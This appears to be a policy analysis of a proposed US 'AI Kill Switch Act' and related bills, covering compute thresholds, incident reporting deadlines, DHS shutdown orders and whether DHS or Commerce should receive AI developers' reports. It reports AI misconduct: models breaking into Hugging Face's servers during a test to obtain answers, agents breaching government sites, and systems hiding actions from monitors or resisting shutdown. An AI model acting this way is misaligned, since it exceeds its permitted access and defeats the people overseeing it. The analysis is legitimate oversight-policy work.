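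Other plausible assumptions move the result by a factor of two or so:

| Price per chip-hour | Share of maximum speed | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 30% | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $2.00 | 40% | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.50 | 40% | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| $1.50 | 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The bill may be stricter than these figures suggest, because it counts the computing power used to develop a system, not just the final training run. That could include failed runs, small experiments and the production of artificial training data. If a developer spends as much on those as on the final run, a final run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be enough to reach the bill's threshold at $2 an hour.

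The threshold will loosen as compute gets cheaper. If the price of an operation falls by 30% a year (not an extreme assumption), $100 million will buy about 1.0 × 10^26 operations after one year, 1.5 × 10^26 after two and 2.1 × 10^26 after three. So the bill would start stricter than a threshold of 10^26 operations and become more lenient after about a year. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $417 million now and about $100 million in four years.

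Better training methods lower the cost further. If they also cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $5.4 million in two years.

The bill also doesn't specify which year's prices apply. If CISA used current prices, a system that cost $139 million to develop would cost $97 million a year later, and the law would no longer cover it, although it would be no less dangerous. CISA could avoid this by using the price at the time of development.

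### Incidents, reports and shutdown orders

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by a system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
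- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so DHS could act before a disaster. But the fourth kind is very broad. Reuters (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*) described it as a risky action that the developer didn't intend, but the definition doesn't generally require risk. One of its examples is a system that disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill doesn't define. If a hospital's AI assistant ignores one instruction about formatting a patient's chart, a cautious lawyer might advise reporting it. CISA could receive many trivial reports, which critics also fear will happen under CIRCIA's definitions.

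Once DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred, it could consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then order the company to take proportionate action. The company might have to suspend certain users, stop the model from answering anyone or shut the system down. It would also have to preserve the weights and operating data, warn users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and DHS would report to Congress.

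Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that its model has been hiding actions from a monitoring system. The developer must report this by 16 March. If DHS orders a shutdown on 17 March, the developer has until 19 March to ask for reconsideration. DHS then has five days to answer, and the request fails if it doesn't. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington until 16 May. Asking DHS to reconsider doesn't suspend the order, so the model would stay off unless the court intervened.

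The quick appeal is reasonable in an emergency, but the 15-day reporting deadline is hard to justify. A power to stop a runaway model is of little use if DHS doesn't hear about the model for two weeks. Requiring a first notice within 24 or 72 hours, with details to follow, would suit the bill's purpose better.

### The July break-in and the testing exclusion

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the problems the incident caused, but the bill's reporting duty and shutdown power probably wouldn't have applied to the incident.

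A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI had already written that this incident "occurred during an internal evaluation," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

DHS could argue that the test ended when the models left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and the models broke in to find the answers to the test. OpenAI could add that it had given the models the goal of solving the test. DHS would reply that OpenAI never intended them to break into another company's servers.

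DHS would have an even harder time making the argument about the unreleased prototype, because the bill covers companies in connection with technology they offer to others, and OpenAI didn't offer the prototype to anyone. DHS might have been able to demand a report about GPT-5.6 Sol but not about the more capable model that worked with it.

The July incident was not the only one of its kind. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described new disclosures that month of AI agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. The exclusion could therefore exempt the kind of incident that built the most support for the bill.

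Some exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them or resisting shutdown, and reporting every instance would help nobody. Congress could keep the exclusion for conduct inside the test environment and end it when a system enters a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to take part. CISA probably couldn't make this change itself. The bill's July text lets the agency update only the definitions of covered entities and covered technology, although Roll Call reported that it would determine which incidents the bill covers.

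As a second example, Lieu's office cited Commerce's use of export controls in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until Commerce lifted the controls later that month.

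Lieu's office fairly called this an awkward use of export law. But the discovery of a weakness doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident, and researchers who find one in a structured test would fall under the exclusion. So even under the bill, DHS might not have been able to issue an order, and Commerce might still have had to use export controls.

### How the bill compares with CIRCIA

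| Provision | CIRCIA | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for binding rules | About 42 months | 90 days |
| Required updates to the rules | None on a fixed schedule | Every year |
| First report | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | 15 days |
| Later reports | Required when substantial new facts emerge | None specified |
| Subpoenas | Only after a request and a 72-hour wait | No prior request needed |
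| Fines for failing to report | None | Up to $2 million a day |
| Power to order a company to act | None | Slowdown, suspension or shutdown |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on how government may use reports | Yes | None |
| Exclusion of reports from evidence | Yes | None |
| Protection of privilege and trade secrets | Yes | None specific |
| Immunity from lawsuits over filing | Yes | None |

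The bill's fines would make it far more expensive for a company to wait until CISA asks for a report. A company that reports six weeks late could owe up to $84 million under the bill, but nothing under CIRCIA. Before fining a company, DHS would have to give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider its good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself. A minor violation wouldn't count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

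A developer that disobeyed a shutdown order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. If it earned more than that from the model, it would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The bill's stronger threat is that DHS could ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, where defying a judge's order would be contempt.

The public-records exemption is broader than CIRCIA's, because it covers any nonpublic information that a company submits under the new section. A competitor couldn't get a developer's test results through a public-records request, even if DHS had obtained them by subpoena. But if a model's conduct kills ten people, families who sue the developer could ask the court for the developer's report to DHS and use it as evidence, which they couldn't do with a CIRCIA report. A developer that gives DHS its lawyers' analysis might also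 lose the right to withhold it from the families.

The lack of a bar on regulatory use is easier to defend, since DHS can't stop a dangerous system without acting on what the company reports. The bill would fine companies for breaking its rules, not for having a model that behaves badly, so DHS couldn't fine a developer just for honestly reporting an incident. Other regulators could still use the report against the developer. Congress could add CIRCIA's privilege clause and its rule excluding reports from evidence without weakening the shutdown power.

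### Whether CISA could write the rules in 90 days

CISA would have to issue rules within 90 days on the updated definitions and on the duties to maintain a shutdown capability and report incidents. Its record on CIRCIA, where the comment period alone lasted 90 days, suggests it wouldn't finish either set of rules in time through the usual process.

Even an optimistic schedule would take much longer than the bill allows. Suppose CISA spent 60 days writing a proposal, 30 days getting White House approval for it, 30 days taking comments, 60 days answering them and 30 days on a second White House review. That adds up to 210 days, with no allowance for a change of leadership or a funding lapse.

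An interim final rule would be faster. DHS issued one for its chemical facility program in about six months, but Congress had told it to use an interim final rule, and the AI Kill Switch Act contains no such instruction. CISA could argue that the deadline gives it good cause to skip public comment, but courts have generally been reluctant to accept that argument.

CISA would have some advantages that it lacked with CIRCIA. The bill already lists what companies must be able to do and when they must report, and it sets default thresholds that apply until CISA changes them. A first rule could repeat most of the statute in a few pages. With explicit permission to issue an interim final rule, CISA could realistically aim for six months, and it might manage 90 days if it postponed the difficult questions. Without that permission, the rule would probably take a year or more.

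The annual updates would let CISA lower the $100 million threshold as compute gets cheaper. But if each update took 210 days, CISA would have only about five months between finishing one and starting the next, and companies would face rules that could change every year. Congress could instead require an annual review, with a new rule only when prices or training methods had changed enough to matter. It could also let CISA adjust the dollar figure by a published formula.

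DHS could order shutdowns from the day the bill became law, but companies would have no duty to report incidents or maintain a shutdown capability until the rules were in place. A missed deadline would prolong that mismatch. If the president signed the bill on 18 December 2026 and the rules took as long as CIRCIA's have so far, it would last until September 2031.

The bill also sets the deadline for CISA's voluntary shutdown standards at 180 days, three months after the mandatory rules are due. Reversing the order would give companies guidance before they had to comply.

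### What DHS still wouldn't know

The bill doesn't require anyone to report a training run or a computing cluster. A developer could plan and complete a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, then use the model internally for years without telling DHS. If it sold the model and met the revenue test, it would have to report incidents but still wouldn't have to give notice of its next run.

CISA would need some of this information anyway, because it can't tell whether a system passes the $100 million test without knowing how much computing power went into it. The bill would let CISA subpoena documents and testimony, so it could ask a developer for its training records. The answers would resemble activity reports, but CISA would have to know whom to ask and would probably ask only after the model was on the market.

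CISA probably couldn't use its rules to require reports on training runs, because the bill lists what those rules must require and training reports aren't on the list. Congress could add them in a sentence or two, but it would also need to change who is covered. A duty that begins only after a company has earned $500 million from a system starts too late to require a report while the system is being trained. For these reports, the compute threshold alone should determine who is covered, whether or not the developer plans to sell the model.

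### Supporters, critics and prospects

Supporters argue that the bill requires something basic. In a statement published by Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when they malfunction. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which also supports the bill, compared shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive faster. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but support for the general idea is little help to Congress in judging the bill's definitions or whether DHS should have the job.

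Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, called the bill a step in the right direction but said addressing the risk of human extinction would take further work.

Critics fear the government would abuse the power. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, overstated the risk in warning that officials could shut down AI "on a whim." DHS would have to find that an incident had occurred, keep its order proportionate and defend it in court. But the loss-of-control definition is loose enough that a determined secretary could find an incident at almost any large developer, and DHS would have to consult other officials but wouldn't need their agreement. A narrower definition would answer much of this criticism.

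Foreign customers may object too. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that other governments were increasingly wary of Washington's control over AI models used around the world. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. The bill makes no exception for users abroad, so an order to shut down a model would also cut them off.

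In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu had called in August for Congress to pass it that year, according to CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In November, he said it could pass in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

The AI Kill Switch Act looks unlikely to pass. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a separate kill switch bill in September, but senators didn't expect it or two other AI bills to move, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Congress is also divided over whether federal AI rules should replace state laws. Lieu's bill leaves state laws alone, and Broadband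 Breakfast reported that he would reject a bill that kept states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, Lieu will have to reintroduce it. He would then be better placed to promote it, because Democrats will control the House and he will be their caucus chair, the fourth-ranking post, to which House Democrats elected him on 18 November. He is also drafting a broader bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which could be a better place for a requirement to report training runs.

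## Homeland Security and Commerce compared as recipients of AI reports

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the summer of 2026, would send AI developers' reports to DHS. Two other House bills on advanced AI from that summer would send them to the Department of Commerce. Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, also sponsors one of the Commerce bills. Both departments already work on AI, but neither appears to collect mandatory reports from developers currently.

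### What DHS does now

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, gave CISA a good deal of AI work, but none of it resembles receiving reports. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to strengthen civilian federal networks and expand the use of AI in defending them. CISA also had to help states and small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

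The order gave the Treasury Department a job that looks more like CISA's usual work. Treasury was to form a clearinghouse, with industry collaborating voluntarily, to check software flaws found by AI and coordinate the repairs. CISA's director is one of three officials Treasury must consult. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in mid-July that the government would bring AI developers and essential services together for this purpose.

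CISA has a larger role in the voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It designed the framework with Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. But the NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and others, and Breaking Defense (2026) described the NSA's role as central. Models qualify based on their hacking ability, so the government wouldn't necessarily learn through the framework about a large training run or a model that is good at biology. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released a coalition letter asking the president to make the framework public (ARI, 2026).

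The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed that DHS lead a center for sharing AI security information, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at Commerce. Like Health-ISAC and similar groups, the center would pass warnings among infrastructure operators. It could make good use of reports on stolen or misbehaving models, but the plan didn't give it the power to demand them.

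### What Commerce does now

CAISI tests advanced models, which is the closest the government has come to working with the contents of a training report. The House Science Committee (2026) described it as a hub for AI technical expertise within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce's measurement and standards agency. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model or answer a question.

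Another part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, does have compulsory powers. It ran the mandatory AI survey of January 2024, and it administers export controls. Commerce used those controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, which in effect took the models off the market for a time.

The June order made little use of this experience. Commerce is only consulted on the review framework, and according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the White House added it to the list of departments to consult only after a May draft. That draft would also have given the government 90 days with each model.

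### Two bills that choose Commerce

Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, the House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is dated 23 June and is mainly about dangerous behavior and abilities. A month later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create a much broader system of oversight under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

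| Provision | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above thresholds that Commerce sets within 180 days | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| First incident report | 7 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Regular reports | None | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, for large developers |
| Notice of each training run | None | None |
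| Fine for failing to report | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a developer to report finding that its model could attack important software, speed up AI research or help amateurs build biological weapons, even if nobody has misused it. Such a report falls between an activity report and an incident report. It would give the government the test results, which are the most useful part of what a training report could contain, without the compute figures or the dates. Developers would also have to report incidents they avoided only by luck, and CIRCIA excludes such near misses.

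The bill borrows most of CIRCIA's protections and fixes the one that is hardest to adapt, the limit on how governments can use reports. Governments couldn't use a report to regulate or penalize the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty, but they could use it to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. This is close to allowing protective orders while barring penalties for honest reporting. However, the bill doesn't let Commerce delay a release, so the department would need another law to do that and might use export controls again.

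The bill also has CIRCIA's main weakness. Nobody would have to report until Commerce wrote a regulation specifying which models are covered, and the bill sets no default threshold in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold in the statute at 10^26 operations, which the July text misprints as "10✖26", or 260. The total includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold would have to report incidents, including the theft of weights and any loss of control over a model. The Act would cover the 80-person lab with $3 billion and no sales, which CIRCIA and the Kill Switch Act would both miss.

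That lab would not have to file the other reports, though. The quarterly summaries and annual registration apply only to a "large" developer, one that over three years has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report to Commerce at least every six months.

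The new Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That works if ordinary models keep getting bigger, but not if better training methods produce dangerous models with less compute. Only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

Neither bill would require developers to notify Commerce before starting a training run. The omission is odder in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, not just its release, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The registration lists a developer's owners, offices and contacts, but not its training plans. Commerce would therefore have no routine way of learning about the training runs it could suspend.

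Both bills would probably have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which the Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion might have missed. The FRONTIER Act excludes tests only when the incident is deception of the developer, so a model that escapes during a test would still count as a loss of control. Moran's exclusion covers behavior that a test alone produces and that doesn't suggest similar behavior in real use. OpenAI would have had trouble showing that about a model that broke into another company. (Moran's version assumes that Commerce had already designated the models, and Obernolte's that they were above the compute threshold.)

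Moran's support for both departments may be consistent. His own bill collects information and the Kill Switch Act stops systems, so he may want Commerce to study models and DHS to handle emergencies. But the two bills overlap. If a model resisted shutdown, its developer would have seven days to tell Commerce and 15 days to tell CISA. If DHS is to handle the emergency, the CISA deadline should be the shorter one.

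The FRONTIER Act would conflict with the Kill Switch Act more directly. It makes Commerce's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, a developer could argue in court that DHS's shutdown order was unenforceable.

A bill's sponsors may prefer the department that their favored committee oversees. Moran's bill would have Commerce notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of serious reports, none of whom chairs a homeland security committee. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would go to the commerce and judiciary committees. The Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors chose DHS, went to the House Homeland Security Committee. These three bills are therefore weak evidence of which department Congress thinks would do the job better.

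The Energy Department is a third candidate. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have it conduct mandatory reviews of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

### The departments compared by function

Under current law, Commerce has more power than DHS to demand information from AI developers. It has used the Defense Production Act to make developers answer questions, and export law lets it demand records from companies subject to the controls. When the CIRCIA rule takes effect, DHS will be able to subpoena companies about cyberattacks, but not about how they train AI models. Commerce's advantage matters mainly until Congress acts, since a new statute could give either department the same power.

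Commerce also has more technical skill than Homeland Security, and Congress would find this advantage harder to change by statute. CAISI's staff have tested dozens of models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security knows the AI chip market because it decides which chips can be exported. Together they could judge both halves of a training report. CISA knows more than either about how hackers steal a model's weights. Neither department has as much expertise as the AI companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) warned that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government is "playing catch-up".

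Both departments have failed to keep intruders out of their systems. In 2024, an intruder reached a CISA system that held chemical facilities' security plans. Hackers linked to China read the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023, and the SolarWinds attackers got into both departments in 2020. The design of the bills may matter more for security than which department receives the reports. The FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general sign up for copies of incident reports, so a description of how someone stole a model could end up in as many as 50 more offices. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from federal public-records requests, but it has no such clause for incident reports.

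The evidence on speed is mixed. Commerce sent out its survey 88 days after President Biden's order, far faster than anything in CIRCIA's history. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the survey permanent, but almost 27 months later there is no final version. CISA's rule is 14 months late, but it has at least reached the White House.

President Trump revoked the order behind Commerce's rule, which explains much of this but also shows that Commerce is no better protected than DHS against a change of administration. Commerce can write export controls without the usual public comment period, much as the Transportation Security Administration can issue emergency directives to pipeline operators. But the FRONTIER Act requires ordinary notice and comment, with 180 days for the main rules, so Commerce couldn't skip the comment period.

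**Intelligence and emergency response.** DHS is clearly better equipped than Commerce. It has its own intelligence office, a CISA operations center that runs around the clock, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. No Commerce agency belongs to the US intelligence community, and the department isn't organized to handle urgent reports outside business hours. This difference matters more than anything else on this list if a stolen model is attacking hospitals, but it hardly matters for a notice that a training run will start in 30 days.

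Developers have let CAISI test models before release without any legal duty, which is stronger evidence of trust than CISA has for AI. That trust may depend on CAISI's lack of power. Developers might share less with it if its findings could lead Commerce to restrict their exports. Commerce's mission also includes promoting American industry, so it could be slow to act against a company whose exports it wants to increase.

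### Arguments for and against DHS

Few people seem to have published a direct argument about which department should receive AI reports. Policy institutes have written more about the arrangements the White House has already made. For example, Rosen and O'Brien wrote in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that the June order directs national security agencies to protect federal systems and creates a voluntary process for developers. The arguments below come mostly from debates over related questions.

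Lieu's office made the best-known case for giving DHS power over AI. It argued that the government had to stretch export law in June because it had no power designed for the purpose. The facts support the need for a new power, but they don't show that DHS should hold it instead of Commerce. The FRONTIER Act would meet that need by giving Commerce an emergency power that covers both American and foreign users.

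Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, want Congress to make the protections in the June order mandatory, Roll Call reported. They think voluntary measures are too weak, but they weren't arguing for DHS in particular. If Congress copied the order into law unchanged, CISA would share the reviews with Treasury and the NSA, while Commerce would remain a consultant. Commerce's CAISI, which has the government's most experienced model testers, would then have no guaranteed role. Congress could fix this by adding CAISI to the group. It would also need to require reports on compute, which the order doesn't mention.

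A more practical argument for DHS is that developers will have to deal with it anyway. If CISA's final rule resembles the proposal, the largest developers will have to report any serious cyberattack to DHS, including a theft of model weights. No bill that sends AI reports to Commerce would remove that duty. This is a good reason to send AI incident reports to CISA, but not a reason to send it training plans.

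The White House has accused CISA of censorship, which suggests that its next budget request might propose cutting an AI office inside the agency. The accusation is weak evidence of how CISA would handle a training report.

Senator Rand Paul asked whether the chemical facility program duplicated other programs, and that question is more serious when applied to AI. If DHS hired its own biologists and engineers to read test results, it would duplicate CAISI at a time when the government has too few such people. DHS could borrow CAISI's staff instead, but then there would be much less reason to send the test results to DHS.

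President Trump told reporters in September that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. That objection applies to any recipient of AI reports. The companies' disclosures that summer give it some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic described embarrassing incidents without a federal duty to do so. But companies choose when to make voluntary disclosures, and outsiders can't count the incidents that companies don't disclose.

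### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 puts self-policing into practice. It has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to Mascellino, the committee receives the reports. Neither DHS nor Commerce gets a copy under the accord.

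The companies at first gave no dates. In early December the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

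The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon, which run some of the largest AI clusters, because only Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to it.

These commitments could still make a reporting law easier to write. A developer with an internal safety team and an auditor will have most of the facts a completion report would require. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Congress would then have to add a government recipient, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring assessors to send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.

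The White House chose neither Homeland Security nor Commerce to lead its AI task force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. A defense official, Emil Michael, is building the early-warning system for AI labs. If that system works, developers might report dangerous incidents to the Pentagon first. Gold reported that the task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of AI risk. The first, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, is CISA's subject, and the third, control and accountability of models, is closer to CAISI's.

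### Splitting the reports between the two departments

Commerce has more expertise in AI models and DHS has more in emergencies, so Congress could require activity reports to go to Commerce and incident reports to go to CISA. The deadlines below are examples.

| Event | First report | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| A developer plans a training run above the threshold | Commerce, 30 days before the start | CISA gets the developer's name, the site and an emergency contact |
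| The run ends | Commerce, within 30 days | CISA gets results on hacking ability |
| Tests find an unexpected dangerous ability | Commerce, within 7 days | CISA, if the ability threatens infrastructure |
| Hackers steal a model's weights | CISA, within 72 hours | Commerce, within 24 hours of the report |
| A model enters someone else's systems | CISA, within 72 hours | Commerce, within 24 hours of the report |

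Suppose the developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations files its first report with Commerce on 30 January 2027 and starts the run on 1 March. On Monday 10 May, 70 days into the 87-day run, it discovers that hackers have copied the unfinished model. It reports to CISA by Thursday 13 May, and CISA sends a copy to Commerce by Friday.

CISA can now look for the hackers and warn other developers about the weakness they used, but it doesn't know how dangerous the stolen model is. Commerce has the January report and perhaps some early test results, and CAISI can estimate what a four-fifths-trained model could do. Without the January report, officials would have to get all of this information from a company in the middle of a crisis. So the design works reasonably well here, provided the two departments share what they know.

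The law doesn't currently guarantee that Commerce would share AI training reports with Homeland Security. CIRCIA's 24-hour sharing rules cover cyber incident reports but not training reports, so Congress would have to require the sharing. An agreement between the departments might be enough in theory, but CIRCIA's reliance on such agreements to prevent duplicate reports has been a poor precedent so far.

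Sharing also wouldn't let Commerce act on everything it received. If Commerce learned only from the developer's CIRCIA report that the company had stored its weights carelessly, the bar on regulatory use would prevent Commerce from ordering it to improve. The clause in Moran's bill that allows agencies to use reports to prevent a risk would solve this if Congress extended it to CISA's AI incident reports.

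Some events could be reported to either department. If a model escapes a test environment but does no damage, a developer could describe it to Commerce as an unexpected test result and take seven days to report it instead of three. Congress could mostly prevent this by applying the shorter deadline whenever an event fits both departments' criteria. It should also accept a report as on time if the developer meets the deadline but sends it to the wrong department, so that an honest mistake doesn't lead to a fine.

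If Commerce and CISA receive separate reports, nobody might compare them. Suppose a developer tells Commerce that a training run stopped for nine days in April, and CISA has no incident on file. The cause may have been a broken cooling system or an attack that the company didn't report. An incident report to CISA could also reveal a training run that the developer never reported to Commerce. An official has to see both sets of reports to notice either discrepancy. A small joint team of CAISI engineers and CISA security analysts could compare them, and would need fewer scarce experts than two separate offices.

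Splitting the reports would offer some protection against the funding problem, though not in a government-wide shutdown, which would affect both departments. During a lapse like the one in early 2026, which affected only DHS, Commerce would keep reading training reports while CISA's operations center handled emergencies.

The design is weakest when a department has to give an order. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS would decide on a shutdown after consulting Commerce, which would know more about the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would decide, but CISA would be the first to learn of the theft or escape. Either arrangement could work, but if the law left the decision to both departments, each could spend the first day waiting for the other.
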